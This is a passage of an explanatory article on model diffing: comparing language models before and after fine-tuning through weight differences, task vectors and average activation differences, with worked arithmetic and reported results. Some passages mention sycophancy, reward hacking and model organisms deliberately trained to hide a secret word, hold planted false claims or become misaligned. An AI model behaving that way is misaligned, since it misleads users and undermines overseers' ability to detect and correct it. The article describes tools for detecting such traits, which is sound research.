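# What the Difference Between Two Language Models Captures, and What Researchers Assume It Captures

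## Comparing two models by subtraction

Model diffing is the study of how two AI models differ, usually one model before and after further training. It is mostly applied to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually subtract a set of the earlier model's numbers from the later model's matching numbers, then study the difference. They often name this difference after whatever the training was supposed to teach, such as kindness or the refusal of dangerous requests. The name may not fit if something else also changed between the two models.

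### Weights, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, and a checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point during training.

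Pretraining teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The base model in a comparison is the model before the training under study, so it can be a raw pretrained model or an existing chatbot.

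A model's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations change with every input. An activation is the vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes for a token at a given layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activation at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier layers contributed. Many researchers also suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If so, adding a vector in that direction should make the model express the concept more, and measuring how far an activation extends in that direction should show how strongly the concept is present.

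To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing opposite ways, regardless of their lengths. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose activations have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it means one arrow accounts for only 1% of the other's squared length.

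### Why the difference looks easier to read

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give the standard argument for model diffing in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. Fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many problems also start in fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole). In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare diffing to version control in software, where a programmer reviews what changed instead of rereading the whole program. Researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, hypothetically, that diffing might have flagged the overly sycophantic update to OpenAI's GPT-4o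 in April 2025 before its public release. The analogy is limited, however, because nobody can read a changed weight the way a programmer reads a changed line of code.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed within 0.00001 of their original values. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% did. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures the size of the change on a relative scale where zero means no change. Two models scored about 0.0014 after reinforcement learning, and 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning.

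A small difference can still be spread across most of a model's weights. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every fine-tuned variant of Qwen3-14B, including those trained with reinforcement learning. Different thresholds for what counts as a change may explain some of the disagreement with Mukherjee and colleagues. But even their sparse updates touched nearly every layer and were close to full rank, so a handful of directions could not summarise them.

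The argument from compute is also getting weaker. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), the coding company Cursor started its model Composer 2.5 from another developer's checkpoint and spent 85% of the model's total compute on its own training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from experiments at several model sizes that reinforcement learning should take a larger share of compute as total compute budgets grow. For models built this way, there is less reason to expect the difference to be small and easy to interpret.

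The choice of checkpoints matters as well. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second, and *GRRR* (2026) splits the total weight change accordingly:

$$W_{\text{RL}} - W_{\text{base}} = (W_{\text{SFT}} - W_{\text{base}}) + (W_{\text{RL}} - W_{\text{SFT}})$$

Here $W_{\text{SFT}}$ is the weights after supervised fine-tuning and $W_{\text{RL}}$ is the weights after reinforcement learning. The weight change from reinforcement learning was only 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the total change. Subtracting the pretrained model from the finished one to find the effect of reinforcement learning would therefore have measured mostly supervised fine-tuning.

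### What researchers subtract

Four kinds of numbers lend themselves to this treatment.

- Weights: the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, which researchers call a task vector.
- Activations: the vectors that two models compute for the same token of the same text, one minus the other.
- Output probabilities: the two models' scores for each possible next token, which *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts to find the tokens that fine-tuning made likelier.
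- Rewards: the log of the probability that the fine-tuned model gives an answer, minus the same figure for the base model, read as a score for that answer.

A related method needs only one model. Researchers commonly build a steering vector by averaging a model's activations over examples of a behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of its opposite. They then add the vector to the model's activations to change what it does. This method compares two sets of text instead of two models, but the same reasoning applies.

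### Four assumptions

Calling the remainder "the trait" takes four assumptions, which researchers do not always state.

1. Only the intended trait differs between the two sides.
2. The trait's effects add up with everything else.
3. The measuring tool shows the difference faithfully.
4. The difference that researchers find is what drives the behaviour.

Subtracting one model from another gives a result whether or not additivity holds, so it is easy to assume additivity without checking it. The running total inside the network and the success of steering both give it some support. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version of the idea, in which linear directions fit only some concepts, and substantial evidence against a strong version, in which they are the best description of all concepts. Model diffing also requires the effects of training to add. If the training answers are both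 kind and long, for example, training on them must change the model by the same amount as training on kindness alone plus training on length alone. The structure of the network doesn't guarantee this, because each step of training starts from weights that earlier steps have already changed.

### What the difference contains

Granting additivity, one can write the measured difference as a sum:

$$\text{difference} = \text{trait} + \text{other properties of the data} + \text{effects of the training procedure} + \text{error of the tool}$$

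Training examples can also share properties other than the trait, such as length, topic, formatting, and the verbal habits of whoever wrote them. Any of these properties that differs between the two sides is a confound.

The difference between two models also depends on the training algorithm, the number of training steps and chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the part due to chance. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B on examples of calling software functions, then repeated the run, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. For each model, they recorded which learned features were active together on 500 ordinary texts and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They then measured the distance between models' sets of links, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing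 in common. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. Supervised fine-tuning therefore had an effect beyond chance, but anyone with a single run would have attributed some of that run's chance effects to the data. The result was less clear for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. After the same 29 training steps, only one of four such models was farther from the base model than the most distant pair of reruns were from each other.

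The same study includes an example of tool error, in which rebuilding the map of links for the same model on a different type of graphics chip changed the result about as much as changing the seed did. A tool's design can also cause errors. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced features that seemed unique to a chat model to the way the tool was trained.

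One subtraction cannot separate the four terms because it gives only their sum. If the trait contributed less and the other properties of the data contributed more by the same amount, the result would be identical. Measuring on more text averages out some of the tool's error, and repeating the training with new seeds averages out random variation between training runs. But every run uses the same data, so the trait's effect remains mixed with the effects of the data's other properties.

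Subtraction does not test the causal assumption, because even a perfectly isolated difference could have no effect on the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in its base. This does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature or that the base model is unable to behave the same way. Chen and colleagues tested whether the features at the source of the displaced links mattered to the computation, and found that they did, about 12 times as much on average as a matched random set at the main setting. But their test of whether the features' role was specific to one stage of training gave reversed results at two of three settings and failed a validity check at the third. Chen and colleagues therefore claim a shift in structure but not a change in mechanism.

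### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries, one for kindness and one for the length of the answer. A developer wants a kinder model and fine-tunes it on a set of kind answers. The people who wrote them took trouble over them, so the answers are also long. The average activation was (2, 1) before training and is (5, 5) after it. The difference is

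$$(5, 5) - (2, 1) = (3, 4)$$

and the developer names it the kindness vector.

The arrow (3, 4) has magnitude $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Its cosine with the kindness direction (1, 0) is 3/5, or 0.6, and its cosine with the length direction (0, 1) is 4/5, or 0.8. The kindness direction therefore accounts for only 36% of the "kindness vector" by squared magnitude, and the length direction accounts for the other 64%.

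Adding the vector to the model's activations is an obvious check, but it would not reveal this mistake. The answers would get kinder, because the vector does contain 3 units of kindness. The mistake shows when the developer uses the vector as a detector and scores each answer by how far it extends in the vector's direction. A short, very kind answer at (5, 0) scores 3, while a long, indifferent one at (0, 5) scores 4. Collecting more examples of the same sort would not help. If twice the training moved the model twice as far, the difference would be (6, 8), which has the same direction.

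The axes in the example are labelled, but in a real model the developer sees a vector with thousands of unnamed entries, and many different training histories lead to the same vector. The data may have taught 3 units of kindness and 4 of length. Or it may have taught only 1 of the 3 units of kindness, and the other 2 came from the procedure, because fine-tuning on any polished answers would have made this model more polite. Both histories give (3, 4). Some of the length may also belong to the trait, since consoling someone takes more words than brushing them off. No measurement can settle whether those extra words count as kindness, so the developer has to decide before trying to remove length from the vector.

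The developer could then train four models, one on each combination of kind or neutral and long or short answers, and compare pairs whose training answers differ in kindness but not in length.

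## Weight differences and task vectors

A task vector compares two models by their weights alone:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0$$

A task vector is the difference $\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0$, where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned model's weights and $\theta_0$ are the base model's. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They proposed that developers could add this difference to a model's weights, or subtract it, to change what the model does without retraining it.

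### Adding, negating and combining

Adding the vectors for tasks A and B to the base model should give one model that is good at both:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_A + \tau_B)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit, and developers usually choose it by trying several values. Negating a task vector gives the weights $\theta_0 - \lambda\tau_A$, which should make the model worse at task A without changing its other behavior. Developers use negation to remove unwanted abilities.

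They can also combine vectors by analogy. Suppose a developer wants a model that writes code from Chinese instructions but has no training data for it. With vectors for English code, English chat and Chinese chat, the estimate is

$$\tau_{\text{Chinese code}} \approx \tau_{\text{English code}} - \tau_{\text{English chat}} + \tau_{\text{Chinese chat}}$$

This works only if going from chat to code changes the weights the same way in both languages, which is the additivity assumption again.

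*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) tested addition and negation on image-text models, which score how well a piece of text fits an image. Adding two task vectors, each at a quarter of full strength, raised average accuracy on the two tasks from about 58% to about 79%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of images, rose by one percentage point. Negation at full strength cut accuracy on the targeted task from 58% to 28%, but it also cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 64%.

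### Why adding weights can work

A network's output is a complicated function of its weights, but any smooth function looks like a straight line close up. For a small change $\tau$,

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\tau$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. In this approximation, the effect of two vectors together is exactly the sum of their separate effects. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) calls the assumption behind the approximation the linearization hypothesis. *First-Order Steering* (2026) gives a reason to use addition. It proves that any smooth merging rule that starts out by moving the weights along each original update must agree with addition when the updates are small.

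The approximation leaves out how the updates affect each other. The leading interaction term is $\tau_A^\top H \tau_B$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Halving both updates halves their separate effects but cuts this term to a quarter.

Suppose a network has only two weights, both starting at 1, and its output is their product. Update A adds 0.1 to the first weight, and update B adds 0.1 to the second. Either update alone gives an output of 1.1, so additivity predicts 1.2 for the two together, but the actual output is 1.21. If each update adds 2 instead, either one alone gives 3, so additivity predicts 5, but the actual output is 9.

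Fine-tuning usually moves weights by a small fraction of their size, which is closer to the first case. But real networks multiply weights across dozens of layers, so a small relative change doesn't guarantee a small cross term.

### Interference and weight disentanglement

Even perfect additivity would not keep tasks apart. If the vector for translation also lengthens the answers to maths questions, the effects may add up exactly and the maths answers will still have changed. Clean addition needs a stronger condition, which researchers call weight disentanglement: each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. In symbols,

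$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_s \lambda_s\tau_s\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } t\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks}\end{cases}$$

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) measures departures from this condition in CLIP, an image-text model. The departures were much smaller in linearized models, which replace the network with its straight-line approximation around the base weights. They were large in every tested pair of tasks when fine-tuning started from random weights. The paper concludes that pretraining produces disentanglement and that the network's structure alone does not. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) finds that linearization works better when developers fine-tune the linearized model directly than when they apply vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to it.

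Ordinary fine-tuning has no such protection. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes simple addition as prone to interference because overlapping updates often conflict. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) defines disentanglement as a property of a set of task vectors, so no one can establish it for a single vector in isolation. A vector that adds well to one vector may interfere with another.

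Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, found severe interference between two task vectors. They made a number theory vector for Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, and added it to 14 of the model's 34 layers. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 39.4% on number theory problems and from 61.3% to 67.0% on algebra. They then added a vector for counting and probability. At half strength, the new vector reduced the number theory gain, and at full strength it eliminated it. With both vectors at full strength, algebra accuracy fell to about 50%, well below the unedited model's 61.3%. Both vectors came from training on mathematics, so updates from similar subjects are not always compatible.

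Interference can also harm particular groups of people without showing in the average. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to detect hate speech, once for each gender or racial group in the data, and added the resulting vectors together. They compared this with fine-tuning on all groups at once, either in full or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. For each method they measured how much the rate of flagged posts and the error rates differed between groups. Adding the vectors did not make the model consistently less fair than the alternatives, though results for some groups declined slightly. These declines are hard to interpret because some groups are small, with 114 posts labelled non-binary against 2,057 labelled women. The fairness measures also changed with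 the strength of the edit, so a developer who tunes it for accuracy alone also affects fairness.

### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

To keep the answer format and the topics of the training set out of a task vector, researchers can fine-tune the same base model twice, on opposite traits, and subtract one result from the other:

$$\theta_+ - \theta_- = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \tau_+ - \tau_-$$

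The base model drops out of the difference, and if effects add, so does anything learned in both runs. Anything specific to one run remains, whether or not the researchers intended it. Random variation between runs also remains. If the two runs have independent random parts of equal length, the random part of the difference is typically about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either one.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, built such vectors for five styles. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the same 7,000 everyday instructions in opposite ways: concisely or verbosely, with easy or hard words, in simple or complex sentences, positively or negatively, and politely or rudely. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen2.5-3B on each of the ten sets, then mixed each pair:

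$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_- + \lambda(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the first model of the pair, and $\lambda=1$ gives the second. Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from −0.5 to 1.5, so they also tested styles more extreme than those in either training set. The measured style changed almost linearly with $\lambda$. Across these pairs and two more that varied the length of maths and coding answers, the typical error was about 9% of the distance between the endpoints.

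Wang and colleagues also added the vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model trained differently from the models the vectors came from. On everyday instructions, one unit of the length vector added about 199 tokens to an answer, compared with 163 in the original models. On school maths problems it added only 61. They suggest that a chat model may be harder to shift in some directions, and that length takes different forms, since longer chat answers contain more examples and longer maths answers contain more steps. The length vector is therefore partly specific to everyday chat.

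The same team scored the training answers on every style, including the ones they were not trying to vary. The sentiment and politeness scores come from classifiers, and higher scores mean more negative or ruder answers.

| Training answers | Tokens | Syllables per token | Negativity (0–4) | Rudeness (0–3) | Quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 37.4 | 1.57 | 1.89 | 1.98 | 0.95 |
| Verbose | 195.0 | 1.57 | 1.79 | 1.98 | 0.93 |
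| Positive | 40.7 | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| Negative | 43.1 | 1.53 | 2.74 | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| Polite | 39.6 | 1.54 | 1.81 | 1.86 | 0.95 |
| Rude | 40.4 | 1.30 | 2.56 | 2.13 | 0.68 |

The concise and verbose answers make a good pair because they differ fivefold in length but little on the other measures. The polite and rude answers match in length, but the rude ones are also more negative, use shorter words and answer the question less well. The two sets differ by 0.75 in negativity, more than half the gap between the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to be positive and those it wrote to be negative. The fine-tuned models learned these differences too. On new instructions, the rude model's answers scored 0.73 for quality, compared with 0.95 for the polite model's.

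Wang and colleagues had told GPT-4o-mini not to vary several styles at once, but the styles still overlapped. They argue that this doesn't undermine their results, because they were testing control over style, not whether styles are independent. That's fair, but the overlap means the politeness vector can't be read as politeness alone. As with kindness and length, some of the overlap may be part of the trait itself, since it is hard to be rude cheerfully.

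*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies two-sided subtraction to traits that matter more for safety, reducing sycophancy and inducing misalignment. The paper cautions that the method may steer only against misalignment that humans can detect. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tests the same method on refusals, using one fine-tune that refuses and one that complies. It compares the resulting model with one whose edit was restricted to selected parts of the network. When the two edited models were matched on how often they refused harmful requests, the one with the two-sided edit almost always refused more harmless requests. A plausible reason is that the fine-tunes differ in their willingness to answer, and that difference alone doesn't teach a model which requests to refuse.

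### What the vector depends on

Lei and colleagues made their number theory vector from 3,865 number theory problems. They summarised its effect as a z-score, the change in accuracy divided by its standard error, where a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. The vector scored 3.41 on number theory and 2.87 on algebra. A vector from 6,155 problems with broader content scored 2.84 on number theory but 4.07 on algebra. A vector from 20,000 problems in mixed domains scored 0.46 on number theory, which is indistinguishable from no edit. Lei and colleagues conclude that the focus of the training data matters more than its quantity.

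The pattern is plausible, but it rests on one dataset of each kind and one small model, and the datasets differ in size as well as focus. The score of 3.41 was also the best of more than 30 configurations. Choosing the best score probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because multiplying the score's p-value of 0.0007 by 30 still gives only about 0.02.

The choice of layers is a bigger complication. When Lei and colleagues added the same focused vector to all 34 layers, as a developer normally would, the score was 0.13. Anyone who tried only that would have concluded that the vector contained nothing about number theory. The weak result for the mixed vector therefore shows only that it did little in the configuration they tried. It could still contain number theory. The successful vector may also be misnamed. It significantly improved performance in five of the seven subjects tested, including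 geometry, so it may consist largely of general habits for working through maths problems or presenting the answers.

Lei and colleagues also tried to keep only the interpretable part of the vector. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, and projected the weight difference onto the directions most active on number theory. The projection kept at most 3.5% of the vector's length and gave no significant gain in any subject. Directions that describe what a model computes evidently capture little of what a weight change contains. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) does the reverse, building a weight edit from a direction in activations, but it doesn't subtract one model's weights from another's.

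A weight difference depends on the starting checkpoint as much as on the data. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, removed the weight changes of medical fine-tuning from three models. The average score on medical tests fell from 72 to 25 in a Llama model, from 80 to 74 in a Qwen model and by less than a point in a Phi model. Removing a complete weight difference restores the starting model, so these drops depend heavily on what the starting model could already do. The Phi model started from a checkpoint that could already follow instructions, while the Llama model started from one that was only pretrained. Tanwar and colleagues also find that such vectors matter for following instructions as well as for medicine, so much of the Llama model's "medical" vector may come from ordinary chat training.

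### The same task in different models

Models with different architectures have different numbers of weights, so nobody can subtract one model's weights from the other's or compare their task vectors entry by entry. A task vector is also meaningful only relative to the weights it started from, so a shared architecture is not enough to make task vectors interchangeable. When Park and Cho copied task vectors unchanged between image-text models that had the same architecture but different pretraining, accuracy stayed at 56.7%.

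Park and Cho therefore compared what fine-tuning did to the models' outputs. They took a fixed set of images $x_i$ and text prompts $p_j$ and recorded how much fine-tuning changed the match between each image and each prompt:

$$D_{ij} = \cos\big(f_{\text{ft}}(x_i), g(p_j)\big) - \cos\big(f_0(x_i), g(p_j)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_{\text{ft}}$ are the functions that turn an image into a vector before and after fine-tuning, and $g$ turns text into a vector. The table $D$ has one row per image and one column per prompt for every model, so tables from different models can be compared. Across six families of models and eight tasks, tables for the same task in different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for different tasks in the same model.

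The task thus shaped the change in behaviour more than the model did, on average. There were exceptions: two tasks that both use satellite images had a cosine of 0.573 within one model. The agreement is also only partial. Suppose each table is the sum of a part that all models share, of length $s$, and an unrelated part of length $r$ that is specific to the model. The expected cosine between two models is then

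$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+r^2}$$

and a value of 0.473 means that the model-specific part is slightly longer than the shared one.

The shared part is still useful. Park and Cho edited models to reproduce tables from other models, and the edited models got 74% to 80% of the improvement that their own tables would have given. Random tables of the same size cut accuracy from 61% to 32%, so the benefit came from the content of the tables, not the size of the edit. These results don't show that the weight changes were alike. They also come from image recognition, where a task has a definite right answer, so they leave open whether a trait such as kindness has a comparable shared part in language models.

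### Different weight changes with the same effect

Many different weight changes can produce the same improvement in a model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) introduced Deletion Tuning, which trains a model only by setting some of its weights to zero. The method gives a score to every weight in one type of matrix, and training adjusts the scores while the weights stay fixed. After training, the method sets the weights with negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the main reinforcement learning experiments, it set fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights to zero.

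On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 60.3% before training, 83.2% after full fine-tuning and 83.6% after Deletion Tuning. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, average scores on six maths benchmarks were 49.4%, 58.4% and 58.5% respectively. The method did worse in small models. A Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 54.4%, against 60.5% with full fine-tuning. The gains depended on training the scores that determine which weights to zero. When Lu and colleagues chose the weights with a standard pruning formula instead, without training, the 8B model reached 60.7% at best.

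Another method in the same comparison picks 0.05% of the weights at random before training and adjusts only those. Llama 3 8B reached 83.1% with this method. Two developers who picked their weights independently would have only about 1 in 2,000 of them in common, so the cosine between their task vectors would be close to zero. If both runs did as well as this one, two almost perpendicular vectors would produce the same skill. A weight difference is therefore one way to implement a behaviour, and changes to other weights could implement it too.

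Full fine-tuning and Deletion Tuning produced equal scores on the maths test, but full fine-tuning changed the models much more in other ways. Lu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each trained model and its base, which is how far apart their next-token probabilities are. In the 8B model, it reached 1.5 with full fine-tuning and stayed at or below 0.05 with Deletion Tuning. On six benchmarks unrelated to the training, full fine-tuning left the Llama models 1.3 to 3.1 points below their starting scores, while Deletion Tuning kept them within one point.

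### Marks left by the training method

LoRA leaves the original matrix $W_0$ alone and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, so their product can act in at most $r$ independent directions, where $r$ is often 16 or less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that this restriction leads LoRA to add strong new directions to the weight matrices. The paper calls them intruder dimensions because they resemble none of the directions in the pretrained matrix. They grow and rotate during training. Full fine-tuning makes smaller changes to the strong directions that already exist, and LoRA does much the same when $r$ is very large. A Llama 2 7B model trained on maths with $r=2048$ had no intruder dimensions.

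A two-sided subtraction removes such marks only where both runs produced them in the same direction. This matters because researchers often make task vectors with LoRA, as Lei and colleagues did.

Lu and colleagues compared the shapes of the updates directly, using the stable rank:

$$\frac{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_m$ measure how strongly an update acts in each of its independent directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The result is therefore roughly the number of directions the update uses. This number was 1 to 2 for LoRA, 66 to 93 for Deletion Tuning and 410 to 650 for the random choice of weights, although all the methods used the same data and number of training steps. LoRA with $r=1$ also shifted the singular values of the 8B model's matrices up to 84 times as much as full fine-tuning did.

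Part of that gap may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning of this model. The comparison is realistic, because each method needs its own rate to work well, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the learning rate.

There is less evidence about random seeds. Chen and colleagues compared activation patterns across their repeated runs, not weights. Park and Cho repeated their fine-tuning with three seeds, and the accuracy of the combined models had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. This suggests that the seed has little influence on the effect of adding vectors, but different weights could have produced the same accuracy.

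These marks make weight differences harder to use for detecting traits. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* proposes checking whether new fine-tuning instilled a trait by taking the cosine between a two-sided trait vector and the newly fine-tuned model's weight difference. Other researchers compare several weight updates to recover hidden traits. A high cosine shows that the two changes share a direction, which could be the trait or the result of similar data and LoRA settings. A low cosine is weak evidence that the trait is absent, because the new training may have produced the same behaviour through different weights.

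## Average activation differences after fine-tuning

Since different weight changes can produce the same behaviour, some researchers compare two models' activations instead of their weights. The simplest summary of the activation differences is their average over many texts. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, this average often reveals the subject, even when the texts are unrelated to it. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

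### How the Activation Difference Lens works

ADL requires access to both models but not to the training data. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model. For a text $x$, the difference at token position $j$ in the middle layer is

$$\delta_j(x) = h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)$$

They averaged it over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, which gave five vectors $\bar\delta_j$.

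The averaging determines what the method can find. Any single difference is the sum of a constant part and a part that depends on the text:

$$\delta_j(x) = c_j + v_j(x)$$

Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the varying part $v_j$ to about a hundredth of its usual size and leaves the constant part $c_j$. ADL therefore measures the shift in activations from fine-tuning that is common to all texts. A change that appears only in rare contexts almost vanishes from the average.

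The team translated vectors into words with Patchscope, a technique that uses a language model to decode an activation. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few unrelated items ("man" then "man", "1135" then "1135", "hello" then "hello") and ends in a question mark. This pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever comes next. They replaced the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and recorded the most likely next tokens. If the vector resembles the activation for "cake", the model should output "cake".

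The output depends on the scale and on the words in the prompt. The team tried 30 scales, and another language model picked the one that gave the largest coherent set of tokens. They also used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked fairly high for all of them. Picking the most coherent set could make a meaningless vector look meaningful. But for the differences, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training at the best of the five positions, and far fewer were relevant when the team computed the same measure for each model's average activations without subtracting.

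The team also tried the logit lens, which passes a vector directly through the model's final output step, and got weaker results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which adapts ADL to look for hidden behaviours, suggests a likely reason, which is that the logit lens assumes directions have the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end.

The last step, steering, adds a scaled $\bar\delta_j$ to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday prompts, using the largest scale that keeps the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained on baking documents responded with something like the opening of a baking manual.

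Patchscope and steering both run on the fine-tuned model, so the vector may only push the model towards text it has already learned. In that case, some of the content comes from the model's weights rather than from the vector. The results are therefore better evidence of what the training was about than of what the vector contains.

### The test on 33 model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual property. Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 of them, made from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights:

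- Twenty had learned false claims, such as bad baking tips, from synthetic documents.
- Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and had become misaligned on other subjects too.
- Six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word.
- One had learned to love cats from lists of numbers.

An AI investigator based on GPT-5 received the Patchscope and logit lens tokens, along with steered and unsteered answers, and could ask both models a limited number of questions. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other investigators received only unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts and could also ask questions.

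| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 1% can't be a share of the 33 organisms, because one organism is 3%. It may be a share of individual runs. The gap is large either way, and it was larger with a weaker investigator, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, which reached a grade of 2 for 97% of organisms with ADL and 12% without it.

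The grading rules matter for interpreting the 91%. A grade of 2 requires identifying only the rough topic, such as that a model's training was about baking. A grade of 4 requires identifying about a quarter of the planted claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. The investigators with ADL were much better at finding the topic than the trait.

The tokens show the same thing. For one baking model, Patchscope produced "culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science", none of which is a false claim. Training on correct baking advice in the same style might well have produced nearly the same vector. It would be misleading to call this vector the model's false belief, because the falsehood is the hardest part of the training to find in it.

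Steering sometimes revealed more. When steered, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks and tripled risk. In three of the six harmful-advice models, the investigator recognised misaligned data or odd behaviour from the ADL results alone.

The trace was also detectable when the difference included other training. For five sets of false claims in each of two models, the team subtracted the pretrained model's activations instead of the chat model's, so the difference included all of the chat training. The tokens and steered text became less revealing, but the investigator's grades did not change significantly. The last stage of training dominated this difference, whereas in the weight comparison described earlier it was such a small part of the total that a subtraction across all stages would have hidden it.

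LoRA does not explain the trace. Most of the model organisms were trained with LoRA, which leaves its own marks on the weights, but the traces were slightly stronger when the team retrained three models on three of the document sets with full fine-tuning.

### Overfitting to a constant topic

Because every document in the baking set is about baking, a model can lower its training loss (its error in predicting the text) by favoring baking at every token, regardless of the preceding text. Minder and colleagues think ADL detects this constant bias, which they suspect is a form of overfitting.

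To test the idea, they removed the direction from the fine-tuned model and measured how well it then predicted text. The edited activation is

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

Multiplying an activation by $P$ keeps only the part that lies along $\bar\delta$, and multiplying by $I-P$ keeps everything else. The edit thus takes the part along $\bar\delta$ from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model. The team made this swap at every token and calculated

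$$\Delta = \text{loss with the swap} - \text{loss without it}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model predicts the text worse without the direction.

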